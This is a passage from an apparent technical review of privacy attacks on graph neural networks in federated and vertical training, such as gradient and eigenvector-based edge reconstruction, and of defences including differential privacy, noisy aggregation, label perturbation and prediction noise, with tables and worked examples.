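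Some of the improvement comes from training the autoencoder on other molecules. Xiao and colleagues attacked 50 molecules from each collection and trained the autoencoder on the rest, about 4,000 similar compounds for NCI1. Without the autoencoder, the AUC fell from 0.679 to 0.601. When the autoencoder completes a ring, it uses what molecules usually look like, and the laboratory's gradient may contain no trace of the missing bond.

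### Recovering the structure first

*GraphDLG* separates the two unknowns, recovering the edges first and then using them to calculate the features. The attack applies to models that classify whole graphs. After the last message-passing layer, such a model pools the node vectors, which means that it adds or averages them to get one vector h for the whole molecule. A final layer then computes a score for each class j:

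z_j = w_j · h + b_j.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights w_j is (∂L/∂z_j) h, and the gradient for the bias b_j is ∂L/∂z_j. The adversary can recover h exactly by dividing the first by the second, without any search or auxiliary data. For example, if the weight gradient is (0.8, 1.2) and the bias gradient is 0.4, then h is (2, 3).

The rest of the attack builds on h:

1. The adversary collects auxiliary graphs and runs the shared model on them to obtain their pooled embeddings.
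2. It trains a decoder, a small neural network, to turn each of these embeddings back into the adjacency matrix of its graph. An additional training term, the adapter, compensates for differences between the auxiliary embeddings and those of the victim's graphs.
3. It applies the decoder to h and obtains Â, an estimate of the molecule's structure.
4. It calculates the node vectors one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the original features.

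Step 4 uses an equation that *GraphDLG* proves for every message-passing layer k:

∇W(k) = H(k)ᵀ R(k).

The adversary has seen ∇W(k), and R(k) depends only on the structure, the model's weights and the layers above. With an estimate of the structure, the adversary can therefore calculate R(k) and solve a linear system for the node vectors H(k).

The paper tests the attack on three molecule datasets (MUTAG, PTC_MR and AIDS) and two protein graph datasets (ENZYMES and PROTEINS). The target model is a two-layer graph convolutional network that represents each node with 16 numbers. The baselines are random guessing and seven other attacks, five of which originally targeted other kinds of data, such as images and tables.

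| Dataset | AUC for edges | Best baseline | Correct node types | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.904 | 0.532 | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| PTC_MR | 0.889 | 0.566 | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| AIDS | 0.768 | 0.553 | 62.2% | 53.8% |
| ENZYMES | 0.662 | 0.531 | 60.6% | 52.3% |
| PROTEINS | 0.663 | 0.530 | 62.2% | 49.2% |

The AUC for edges is at least about 25% above the best baseline on every dataset. The gains on features are smaller, at least 5.46% measured by mean squared error.

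One baseline comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of the Data Leakage in Federated Graph Learning* (2024), by Jinyin Chen and colleagues. It adjusts a set of dummy node embeddings H until the gradients match, then computes the edges as σ(HHᵀ), where σ turns each dot product into a probability. Like the similarity attacks on single edges, it treats nodes with similar vectors as linked. It was the best baseline at identifying node types on every dataset except PROTEINS, but its AUC for edges was between 0.475 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The poor edge result is understandable, since the gradient of a model that pools its node vectors contains little information about any single vector.

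The graph classification model that Sinha and colleagues attack feeds all the node vectors into the final layer side by side instead of pooling them. Dividing the gradients would therefore give the adversary each node's vector separately, and the adversary could then compare the vectors as the advertising firm does in vertical training. Pooling thus removes much of the information about the graph's structure before the final layer.

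The three main attacks make different assumptions:

| Attack | Gradients | Other knowledge | What it expects of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | For one graph, or separately for each node | The labels, and in some versions the features or edges | Few edges, mostly between similar nodes |
| Xiao and colleagues | For the client's graph | Many graphs from the same collection | Few edges per node and familiar local patterns |
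| *GraphDLG* | For one graph or a small batch | Auxiliary graphs, possibly from another field | A structure like those of the auxiliary graphs |

*GraphDLG* reports an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55 for the attack by Sinha and colleagues. However, its tests stopped each search after 100 steps, while Xiao and colleagues allowed 1,000.

### Batches of several graphs

A client usually computes its gradient from several graphs at once, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then no longer gives the embedding of any one graph. Suppose a batch contains two molecules with embeddings (2, 3) and (4, 1) and bias gradients 0.4 and −0.3. Their weight gradients are (0.8, 1.2) and (−1.2, −0.3). The client adds the gradients and sends (−0.4, 0.9) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing gives (−4, 9), which resembles neither embedding. With two classes, the gradients for the second class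 are the negatives of those for the first, so dividing them gives the same result and doesn't help separate the molecules.

On MUTAG, the attack's AUC for edges was 0.904 for batches of 4, 8 and 16 graphs, the same as in the main test, even though larger batches should make the attack less accurate. The share of correct atom types did fall, from 74% to between 62% and 68%.

The most likely explanation is that the decoder makes little use of the embedding and mostly reproduces what the auxiliary graphs have in common. Other results support this. The share of correct matrix entries was 93.41% with two, three or four layers, and with 16, 64 or 128 numbers per node. The recovered structure also hardly got worse when the client deleted the small values in its gradient, even at a high rate.

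Pooling also discards the order of the atoms. Renumbering them changes the adjacency matrix but not the pooled embedding, so the decoder can't determine from the embedding which atom is number 5. It has to learn from the auxiliary graphs how datasets usually number their nodes, for instance that neighbours along a chain often have consecutive numbers. This would explain why a decoder trained on the protein graphs of ENZYMES reached an AUC of 0.860 on the molecules of MUTAG. With randomly generated auxiliary graphs, whose numbering has no pattern, the AUC was only 0.576 to 0.616.

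A simple test would be to give the decoder the wrong molecule's embedding. If the AUC stayed near 0.90, the predicted bonds would be coming from the attack's auxiliary graphs rather than the embedding.

The recovered features raise a similar doubt. Step 4 calculates them from the estimated structure, yet when random auxiliary graphs made the structures much worse, the share of correct atom types stayed at exactly 74.35%. An approximation may explain this. To solve the equations, the adversary needs to know which numbers ReLU set to zero in the last layer, but pooling hides this. *GraphDLG* therefore assumes that ReLU set none of them to zero, and the equations then determine only a weighted sum of the atoms' vectors.

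For example, let carbon be (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1), and suppose a molecule has two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, all weighted equally. The adversary learns that the three vectors add up to (2, 1). Many solutions fit this sum, and a standard solver returns the smallest, which gives each atom the vector (0.67, 0.33). All three look like carbon, so two of the three guesses are correct. The adversary has learned something about the molecule's composition, but it doesn't know which atom is the oxygen.

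### Generating similar graphs

Keji and Dibbo study reconstruction outside joint training, with an adversary who queries a finished model. Their two attacks use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial graphs and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In one attack, the generator receives a real graph and the label the model predicts for it. In the other, it receives the model's embedding of a graph and a label.

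They conclude that an adversary can reconstruct high-quality graphs, but their experiments don't show that it can recover the graphs in the training data. They split each dataset in half, trained the target model on one half, and both trained and tested the attack on the other. The first attack also starts from a graph that the adversary already has.

Keji and Dibbo's four measures compare the general similarity of graphs, and none counts how many edges the adversary got right. On NCI1, at the middle of three noise settings, their first attack scored 0.109 on one measure of the difference between real and generated graphs, about half the 0.217 of an earlier type of generator. This shows that the new generator produces more realistic compounds. But an adversary with half of NCI1 could train a generator to do that without querying the model, so Keji and Dibbo would need to compare their attack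 with such a generator to show how much the model leaks.

### Rebuilding a graph from its eigenvectors

Some systems have clients share a summary of their graph's structure instead of, or in addition to, gradients. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* studies summaries made of eigenvectors of the Laplacian. In its simplest form, the Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where D here contains each node's number of neighbours. An eigenvector u assigns a number to every node such that multiplying u by L only rescales it:

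L u = λ u.

The factor λ is the eigenvalue. If u has length 1, λ equals the sum of (u_i − u_j)² over all edges. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore give linked nodes similar numbers, and clients share these eigenvectors first.

Suppose a knows b and b knows c, but a and c don't know each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Someone who has all three, with their eigenvalues, can multiply them together to get L back and read off every edge. If the client withholds the last one, the adversary can still estimate the edges with the heat kernel:

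H = Σ e^(−tλ) u uᵀ, summed over the eigenvectors it has.

The complete heat kernel describes how much heat flows from one node to another along the edges in time t. With t = 0.8 and only the first two eigenvectors, the entry is 0.33 for both a–b and b–c, and 0.11 for a–c. Keeping only the pairs with entries above 0.2 recovers the friendships exactly.

The paper's attack applies this method to fragments. Its eavesdropper doesn't see one embedding of the whole graph. It sees a separate embedding for each patch, which consists of a node and everyone within one or two steps of it, and it knows which nodes are in each patch. The attack then assembles the patches:

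1. It estimates the edges inside each patch with the heat kernel.
2. It scores how reliable each patch is. Patches score higher if there is a large gap between the last eigenvalue the client shared and the first it withheld, and if their nodes have different numbers of neighbours, because symmetrical patches are hard to align.
3. It takes two overlapping patches and aligns them using the nodes they share. This is necessary because the coordinates have no fixed orientation. For instance, (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) describe the same pattern. The attack repeatedly picks a few shared nodes at random, computes the rotation or reflection that best maps one patch onto the other, and checks how many of the other shared nodes also fit.
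4. If enough nodes fit, it joins the patches. It demands more agreement when a patch is unreliable.
5. It readjusts all the rotations in each assembled piece together, because small errors add up from patch to patch. Finally, it guesses edges between separate pieces by counting how often two nodes appeared in the same patches.

The attack produces large pieces, or islands, rather than one complete graph. The paper compares it with five other methods on nine datasets, including Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the social network BlogCatalog. The attack had the highest F1 score on seven.

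The attack's success with eigenvectors is stronger evidence of extraction than the results on gradients. The client computes the eigenvectors from the edges alone, without features or labels, so homophily can't explain the success. Deleting a friendship changes the Laplacian and therefore the data the adversary receives.

However, the setting favours the adversary. In Cora, a paper and its direct neighbours make up about five nodes on average, while the clients in these experiments share up to 16, 32 or 64 eigenvectors per patch. For most one-step patches, the clients therefore share every eigenvector, and without noise the adversary could calculate the edges exactly. It may not need the eigenvectors at all. If it knows that a patch consists of Ann and her direct friends, it can identify her friends from the list of members.

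Larger patches are a better test. The paper proves that the heat kernel recovers all edges of a patch if the gap between linked and unlinked pairs is more than twice the error bound e^(−tλ), where λ is the first eigenvalue the client withheld. The experiments use t = 0.8 and a degree-normalised Laplacian, whose eigenvalues are at most 2. Twice the error bound is then at least 0.404, but no entry for two different nodes can exceed 0.399. The guarantee therefore never applies in these experiments once a client withholds an eigenvector, and the evidence for larger patches is purely experimental. The paper also argues that an adversary could recover a whole graph from a single embedding, given enough eigenvectors, but it describes this argument as heuristic and leaves parts of the proof open.

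### Intercepting a single upload

Clients can also limit what an eavesdropper can collect by communicating only once. In *One-Shot Federated Graph Learning via High-Fidelity Proxies and Transferability-Guided Collaboration* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), each client trains a generator to produce artificial nodes that resemble its own, then uploads the generator's weights and a typical feature vector for each class. The server uses these to build artificial graphs and trains on those graphs.

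Jiang and colleagues tested what an eavesdropper could do with everything the clients upload. To use a generator, the eavesdropper has to feed it random numbers from the right range, which it doesn't know. They tried four guesses for the centre of this range (0, 30, 60 and 90) and three wide ranges, from ±100 to ±300. They then built artificial graphs from the generators' outputs and trained models on them. On Citeseer and Actor, with ten clients, these models were much less accurate than the original system, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the intercepted updates were insufficient to recover useful private information.

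The test supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures only whether the stolen data are good for training a model. An adversary could fail to get useful training data and still identify some people's features or friendships. The test also leaves out the server, which is better placed than the eavesdropper because the system works only if the server can produce usable artificial graphs.

This system probably still reveals few individual edges, because the clients create the edges of the artificial graphs by linking nodes with similar features, not by copying real edges. The real edges affect the upload only indirectly, through the training of the generator. An adversary who treated the artificial edges as friendships would be guessing based on homophily, the tendency of similar people to be friends.

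## Defences that add noise to the graph or its representations

The social network can make its edges harder to infer by adding random noise to the graph before its model uses it, or to the vectors the model computes. Most defences of this kind aim for differential privacy, so what they protect depends on exactly what that guarantee covers.

### Protecting an edge or protecting a person

Systems that add Gaussian noise use a slightly weaker form of edge-level differential privacy than the one given earlier. For any two graphs G and G′ that differ in one edge, and any set S of outputs, it adds a term δ to the limit:

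P(M(G) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(G′) ∈ S) + δ.

The term δ is a small probability that allows for rare outputs which reveal more than ε permits.

Node-level differential privacy has the same formula, but G and G′ differ in one person, including that person's features and all of their edges. Suppose Ann has 50 friends and δ is 0. An edge-level guarantee of ε = 1 hides each friendship separately, but the guarantee for all 50 together weakens to ε = 50, so an observer may well learn that Ann is popular. The edge-level guarantee also doesn't cover her age or whether she clicked on an advertisement. A node-level guarantee covers all of this. It also covers single edges, but at twice the ε, because removing one friendship takes two steps, removing Ann and then adding her back without it.

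Node-level privacy is much harder to achieve than edge-level privacy. In one layer of message passing, a new edge changes the vectors of two people, whereas removing someone with 100 friends changes the vectors of all 100. Node-level privacy also conflicts with the purpose of vertical training. The advertising firm needs a vector for Ann that helps predict what she will do, and a vector that hardly depends on her data is useless for that. Edge-level privacy avoids this conflict because the vector can still depend on her features and, loosely, on her friends as a group.

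Neither guarantee stops an adversary from guessing an edge from other information that is correlated with it.

### Why private training is not enough

The standard way to train a model privately is to limit each training example's contribution to the gradient and add noise to the total, so that the finished weights reveal little about any one example. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the graph at prediction time. The social network still passes messages along its real edges whenever it computes representations.

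A similarity attack reached an AUC of 0.998 on Cora even against an untrained two-layer network, whose random weights contain no information about the graph. To protect the edges, noise has to be added before or during message passing.

### Randomised response

The simplest method is to add and remove edges at random. For each pair of people, the social network keeps the true entry of the adjacency matrix with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, then runs its model on the altered graph. At ε = 1, it keeps about 73% of the entries.

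Reversing entries at random badly damages a sparse graph, because nearly all the entries are zeros. The table shows the expected effect on Cora, which has 5,278 edges and 3.66 million unlinked pairs.

| ε | Real edges kept | False edges added | Share of edges that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,858 | 984,000 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 5,183 | 65,800 | 7% |
| 6 | 5,265 | 9,050 | 37% |
| 8 | 5,276 | 1,230 | 81% |

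False edges outnumber real ones until ε reaches about 6.5, a level at which the formal guarantee is very weak. Wu and colleagues prove that for any attack on the altered graph, the false positive rate and the share of missed edges add up to at least

1 − √(1 − e^(−ε)).

A sum of 1 is no better than guessing, and a sum of 0 is perfect. The limit is 0.20 at ε = 1 but 0.001 at ε = 6. At ε = 6, an adversary who took the altered graph as true would classify 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but nearly two thirds of the edges it named would be false. In a sparse graph, a weak guarantee can therefore give some practical protection, at least to an edge that the adversary has no other reason to suspect.

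### LapGraph

LapGraph, a method from the *LinkTeller* paper, adds Laplace noise, typically about 1/ε in size, to the entries of the adjacency matrix and then turns the results back into zeros and ones. If the social network keeps only the largest entries, as many as it has edges, the altered graph stays as sparse as the original, but most of its edges may be false. For Cora at ε = 6, a calculation with these rules gives about 1,940 real edges and 3,340 false ones. The share of real edges is 37%, as with randomised response, but LapGraph also removes almost two thirds of the original edges.

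Zari and colleagues tested LapGraph in vertical training on four graphs, with ε from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentages for Cora.

| | No defence | LapGraph, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 84.0 | 59.7 |
| Attack on gradients | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Attack on predictions | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Attack on the adversary's own representations | 65.8 | 76.9 |

On one graph, LapGraph lowers the model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and every attack works slightly or considerably better than before. Results on the other three graphs are similar, and Zari and colleagues conclude that LapGraph is largely ineffective.

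The counterfactual test shows why. In the gradient attack, the adversary guesses edges from matching labels, not from whether the edge exists, so noise that hides edges can't change the guesses. The same is largely true of attacks that use the model's predictions. The predictions remained useful to the adversary even though the model did much worse on new nodes, probably because some of the attacked pairs were pairs of training nodes, whose labels a model can learn even from a graph with many wrong edges.

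These results don't show that LapGraph fails to hide edges, because none of the attacks compared the vectors that the social network computes from its graph, where an individual edge is easiest to detect. Anything the social network computes from the altered graph has the same privacy guarantee as that graph. Even if the advertising firm reconstructed the altered graph perfectly from the representations, only about 37% of the edges it found would be real. LapGraph therefore hides individual edges, but it greatly reduces accuracy and doesn't alter the label information from which an adversary can guess them. Zari and colleagues propose altering the labels as well.

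### Noisy aggregation

The social network can also leave its graph intact and add noise during message passing. In each layer of noisy aggregation, the model does the following:

1. It scales every person's vector to length 1.
2. It multiplies the vectors by the layer's weight matrix W and combines each person's result with those of their neighbours, for example by adding or averaging them.
3. It adds a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each entry of the result.
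4. It applies the non-linear function and passes the new vectors to the next layer.

The scaling in step 1 limits how much one friend can contribute to Ann's sum. Without it, a friend with a very long vector could change the sum so much that the noise wouldn't hide the friendship.

Noise in step 3 also disturbs the model less than false edges do. When a person has many friends, the model adds noise only once, to the friends' combined vector, whereas randomised response may connect that person to hundreds of strangers.

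Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how well any attack can detect an edge between Ann and Ben:

- In one layer, the edge changes only Ann's and Ben's combined vectors. With adding, averaging or the graph convolutional rule, each changes by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.
- The noise makes the vectors with and without the edge overlap. A standard measure of how easily they can be told apart, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the squared total change divided by 2σ². This is at most ‖W‖²/σ².
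- Every further layer adds a term of the same kind.
- A general inequality converts the total into a limit on errors.

For every pair of nodes, the false positive rate and the probability of missing an edge then add up to at least

1 − √(1 − exp(−C Σ‖W_l‖²/σ²)),

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l and the sum covers all layers. The constant C is 1 for graph convolutional networks and for models that add or average. It is 4 for graph attention networks and for models that take the largest value in each entry, because one neighbour can change their results more.

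The table gives the limit for a model with two layers, each with ‖W‖ = 1.

| σ | C = 1 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

At σ = 1 and C = 1, the limit is 0.07, which would allow an attack that finds 93% of the edges with no false alarms. At σ = 4, the limit is 0.66, which would allow one that finds 34%. The real protection is better because the last step of the proof is not exact. A calculation specific to Gaussian noise raises the two limits to about 0.32 and 0.80.

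The guarantee holds against a much stronger adversary than the advertising firm, one that can know the model's weights and the vectors from every layer. The proof compares graphs that are identical except for the one edge. The limit is also a worst case. In a model that averages friends' vectors, a new friend can only slightly change the vector of someone who already has 99, so that person has more protection than the formula indicates.

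However, the formula covers only one computation of the representations. In vertical training, the social network sends new ones in every pass over the data. If it adds fresh noise each time, the terms from all the passes add up, and after 300 passes at σ = 4, the limit is practically zero. An adversary can average the vectors it has saved, which cancels out much of the noise. To give a meaningful guarantee, a protocol has to account for the whole training period.

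### The measured trade-off on Cora

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models with noisy aggregation on three citation graphs and attacked the test nodes' representations by measuring the cosine similarity between them. They trained the models in two ways and varied the length of the representations from 32 to 8,192 numbers.

One set of models kept ‖W‖ close to 1 in every layer, with σ between 0 and 1. In these models, stronger privacy meant lower accuracy, as expected. At σ = 0.01 and 0.05, the attack on Cora still had some success, especially when the representations had few dimensions. Adding dimensions weakened both the attack and the model, because limiting ‖W‖ limits the norm of the useful part of the vector, while the norm of the noise grows with each dimension. At σ = 0.05, the noise has a typical norm of 0.28 in 32 dimensions and 4.5 in 8,192.

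The other models had no limit on their weights and used σ = 1, 2 or 4. On Cora, with representations of more than 1,024 numbers, the attack's AUC fell below 0.6, while the model still classified more than 70% of papers correctly.

But these models had almost no formal protection. Wu and colleagues found that ‖W‖ grew rapidly with both the noise and the length of the representations. The models had learned to amplify the useful part of the vector enough that the noise had little effect. If ‖W‖ were 20 in both layers, for example, the sum of the squares would be 800, and at σ = 4 the lower limit on an attacker's error would be practically zero.

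So the attack failed on these vectors, but the theorem doesn't rule out another attack that could recover every edge from them. Cosine similarity treats all entries of a vector the same. An adversary who knew which directions the weights amplify could look only at those and ignore most of the noise. The final layer could still predict the papers' fields from the vectors with over 70% accuracy, so useful information survived. That information may be mostly about labels, but a failed similarity attack can't establish this. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack has limitations as a tool for auditing private models.

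These experiments also did not measure the accuracy of a model with the limit of 0.66, which is the result a company would most need. Only the models with unlimited weights used σ = 4. With ‖W‖ near 1, the strongest noise tested was σ = 1, where the limit is 0.07.

Adding layers makes it harder to balance accuracy and protection, because each layer adds a term to the formula. To keep the same guarantee with four layers instead of one, σ has to double. In tests at σ = 0.05 with 128 numbers per vector, a single layer usually gave the best combination of accuracy and protection.

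Wu and colleagues also compared noisy aggregation with randomised response, using a two-layer graph convolutional network. When the similarity attack was equally successful against both defences, the network was more accurate with noisy aggregation on all three graphs. This comparison has the same weakness, because it measures privacy by one attack. Randomised response also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the weights.

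### A design for vertical training

Some of the same researchers had already built noisy aggregation into VESPER, a complete system for vertical training. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the system for a case in which one company has the graph and the features and another has the labels. The company with the graph first processes each person's features without using any edges. It then passes messages, adding noise in every layer, and sends the noisy vectors from all the layers to the other company, which combines them into a prediction. The privacy guarantee already covers the vectors from every layer, so sending them all does not weaken it.

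Adding noise in every layer keeps the effect of an edge small. Without it, one edge could change the vectors of many people after several layers, and noise added only at the end would have to hide all of these changes. VESPER also trains on small random batches and samples a limited number of neighbours. Each edge affects only some of the batches, which reduces the total privacy loss. VESPER's ε covers all of training, unlike the limit above, which covers a single computation.

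How well adding noise works depends on how many neighbours a node has. If a model adds up vectors of length 1, the sum for someone with 400 similar friends is long compared with the noise, but the noise may drown out the sum for someone with two. Payment networks contain many accounts with fewer than five neighbours. Averaging the vectors doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the noise has to be large enough to hide an edge of a person with only one friend.

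For such graphs, VESPER includes a variant of the graph convolutional network that passes messages only to people with a minimum number of neighbours and gives everyone else a vector based on their own features. With a minimum of ten, one edge can change the results by only about a seventh as much as in a model that adds up neighbours' vectors, so the noise can be correspondingly smaller. The formula behind this assumes that everyone has at least ten neighbours both with and without the edge, so it doesn't obviously cover someone with exactly ten, who would switch to the feature-based vector after losing one.

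The table shows results at ε = 4, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues call moderate privacy. Products is a graph of Amazon products, and Finance contains users of a large online payment system and the transactions between them. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for Finance, where they are AUC times 100.

| | Products | Reddit | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges used | 61.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
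| VESPER, adding | 71.3 | 82.3 | 67.0 |
| VESPER, graph convolutional network | 67.6 | 89.9 | 73.6 |
| Graph convolutional network without protection | 78.3 | 94.6 | 80.1 |

On Products and Reddit, which have many well-connected nodes, VESPER keeps more than half of the graph's benefit. On Finance, the version that adds does worse than a model that ignores the edges. The other version gains 2.3 points from the graph, compared with 8.8 without protection. That gain may be too small to justify the payment company sharing anything computed from its transactions.

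The older vertically federated network of Chen and colleagues, described at the beginning, does far worse at the same ε. It reached only 26.9% on Products and 19.4% on Reddit after Wu and colleagues recalculated its privacy loss.

The guarantee at ε = 4 is also weaker than the word "moderate" implies. Ignoring δ, it allows an adversary with a false positive rate of 1% to detect up to 55% of edges. VESPER sets δ to 1 divided by the number of edges, which is loose enough that publishing one randomly chosen edge and nothing else would satisfy the definition with ε = 0.

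Wu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the trained models with membership inference. With enough noise, the attack's AUC fell to about 0.5. This is encouraging, but edge-level privacy doesn't guarantee protection against membership inference, so a better attack might still succeed.

### Noise against spectral reconstruction

*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* describes an attack that assembles a graph from the eigenvectors of small overlapping patches. This attack is more resistant to noise, and it kept 75% of its original F1 score when clients added Gaussian noise to each embedding at ε = 2.

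This does not contradict the guarantee, which applies to each embedding separately. An edge-level guarantee of ε = 2 for everything the clients share would limit an adversary with a false positive rate of 1% to detecting about 7% of edges. But one edge can appear in many patches, especially if the patches are large. Suppose Ann and Ben are friends and have eight mutual friends. If every patch consists of a person and their direct friends, the edge between Ann and Ben appears in ten patches, their own two and those of the eight mutual friends. Adding up the privacy losses gives a total of ε = 20, at which the guarantee is practically meaningless.

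Noise in the eigenvectors also doesn't hide the lists of who is in each patch, and these lists can be enough to identify someone's direct friends. Comparing the attack with one that uses only these lists would show how much of the remaining 75% comes from the eigenvectors. That percentage is relative to the F1 score without noise, so a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.6, and one of 0.4 would fall to 0.3.

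Clients who want to protect their edges would need to set one privacy budget for all the patches and add much more noise to each.

### Metric differential privacy

Clients in horizontal training have a similar problem when they exchange embeddings of single nodes. A standard guarantee has to hide the difference between any two possible embeddings, including the most dissimilar ones. Guo and colleagues argue that the noise this requires would make the embeddings useless. They instead use metric differential privacy, which protects similar inputs more strongly than dissimilar ones:

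P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here x and x′ are two possible embeddings and d(x, x′) is the distance between them. For embeddings of length 1, Guo and colleagues prove that if a client shares a node's embedding R′ times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₀, the total privacy loss at distance ρ is

ε(ρ) = min over α > 1 of [ R′αρ²/(2σ₀²) + log((α − 1)/α) − log(δα)/(α − 1) ].

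α is only a tool of the proof, and one chooses its value to make the result as small as possible. The table lists the formula's values for ten releases with σ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Distance ρ between two embeddings | Total ε |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.77 | 14 |
| 2 | 49 |

Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the last row covers every pair and is the standard guarantee. Its ε of 49 is too large to guarantee any privacy in practice. The first row offers real protection, but only between very similar accounts.

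Guo and colleagues choose ρ from the data. They measure the distance from each account to its k-th nearest neighbour and set ρ to be at least as large as this distance for a chosen percentage of accounts, for example 90%. For those accounts, an adversary can't reliably tell the released embedding from the embeddings of the k most similar accounts. Guo and colleagues assume the adversary sees every message and knows which accounts each client updated in each round, so they can't reduce the privacy loss the way VESPER does, by relying on the adversary's uncertainty about who was in a batch.

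In the experiments on simulated bank transfers, moderate noise had a limited effect on accuracy. Even with strong noise, the system remained competitive with federated averaging, in which clients share no embeddings. However, the theorem assumes vectors of length 1, while the experiments allowed lengths up to 5, which would require five times as much noise for the same guarantee.

Metric privacy gives little protection to an edge that substantially changes a person's embedding. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben had nothing in common and no other friends, and their friendship moved Ann's vector from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). After scaling to length 1, these vectors are 0.77 apart. With the settings in the table, the privacy loss for this edge is about 14, compared with 1.3 between Ann and an account at distance 0.1. The method is better suited to hiding small differences between customers' features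 than a link between dissimilar customers.

It also protects unusual accounts least. If ρ covers 90% of accounts, the remaining 10% lack k close neighbours, so they stand out the most. In a system for detecting money laundering, these may include the criminals, but also customers whose finances are merely uncommon. Even an account with many close neighbours can still lose its privacy if they all share the same sensitive attribute, because the adversary can infer that attribute without knowing which account it is looking at.

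## Defences that change labels or outputs, and cryptographic protection

Because the gradient attack depends on labels, Zari and colleagues propose that the advertising firm train on labels that are partly false.

### Changing the labels

The firm first chooses a budget B, the largest share of labels it is willing to change. It then looks for new class shares α_c that minimise the accuracy of the label attack. In a sparse graph, this accuracy is almost exactly the class diversity, 1 − Σα_c², so the firm maximises

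Σα_c², subject to Σ max(0, α_c(old) − α_c) ≤ B.

The sum grows fastest when people move from the smallest classes to the largest one. In Cora, the largest class has 30% of the papers and the smallest has 7%, so a budget of 5% moves most of the smallest class into the largest. The formula then predicts an attack accuracy of 79.2%, and Zari and colleagues measured 79.1%.

The table gives their results for Cora in percent. The missing values appear only in a chart.

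| Budget | Accuracy of the trained model | Attack on gradients | Attack on own representations | Attack on predictions | Attack on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| 0.05 | 73.9 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| 0.30 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 57.2 | – | – |
| 0.90 | 29.8 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 64.2 | 0.14 |

At a budget of 0.30, the model is about as accurate as with LapGraph at ε = 6, but the gradient attack reaches only 63.1% instead of 82.2%. Zari and colleagues conclude that changing labels gives the better trade-off.

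The defence still does considerable harm to the model. The shop can judge 71.3% of pairs correctly from its own features, which false labels don't affect. The gradients become less useful to the shop than these features at some budget between 0.05 and 0.30. Above that budget, changing more labels makes the model worse without weakening the shop's best single attack.

At 0.90, the model is almost useless. Since 30% of the papers already belong to the largest class, changing 70% of the labels is enough to make them all the same. A model trained on those labels predicts the same field for every paper and is right about 30% of the time, close to the 29.8% in the table.

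This also explains the label attack's accuracy of 0.14%. When all labels match, the attack declares every pair linked, so it is correct only for the pairs that have an edge. Their share is the density of Cora, 0.14%. The earlier formula gives the same result, because h is now 1 and the class diversity is 0:

Acc = 2d − d + 0 = d.

The attack finds every edge, but it also wrongly labels 3.66 million unlinked pairs as linked. Its AUC is 0.5, and its accuracy would be 50% on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

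Accuracy over all pairs is therefore a poor measure of what labels reveal about edges. Suppose the firm shuffled Cora's labels at random among the papers. Matching labels would no longer be evidence of an edge, but the attack's accuracy would fall only from 82.1% to 81.9%, because the class shares would stay the same. Shuffling would be almost useless as a defence if judged by the quantity that Zari and colleagues minimise.

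The other attacks were probably tested on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so their scores should be compared with 50%, not 0.14%. The gradient attack's remaining 58.9% can't come from the labels if these are all the same, but it may come from the companies' features or the edges.

Minimising this quantity is also risky when one class is rare. If 3% of people clicked on the advertisement, a budget of 3% allows the method to relabel all of them as people who didn't click, which leaves the model nothing to learn. The defence works only against passive parties, since the firm keeps the true labels.

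### Moving the cut layer

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the labels unchanged and moves layers from the passive parties' bottom models to the active party's top model. This made labels harder to infer from representations on some image datasets. The full model's accuracy hardly changed, and on SVHN it stayed within 0.6 percentage points wherever the model was split. Liu and colleagues say the defence adds no overhead because the total number of layers is the same, although the active party has to run more of them.

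In a graph neural network, only some layers can move to the server. The shop could shorten its bottom model, but the social network can't give the server a message-passing layer without also giving it the edges that layer needs. Moving the cut also does little to stop the gradient attack, which worked almost as well when the server's network was deeper. The defence is therefore mainly useful against a shop that tries to infer labels from its own trained bottom model.

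### Disguising predictions

A company can also alter the predictions it gives out. *GRID* adds noise to a model's predictions after training, so the model doesn't change. On Cora, the predictions for linked nodes have an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.63 for unlinked nodes. The noise makes the predictions for linked nodes about as similar as those for nodes several steps apart, usually three. If it made them as dissimilar as possible, an adversary who knew about the defence could look for unusually dissimilar pairs.

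The noise has to meet three conditions:

- The most probable class stays the same.
- The probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- The absolute changes to a node's probabilities add up to at most θ, the distortion budget.

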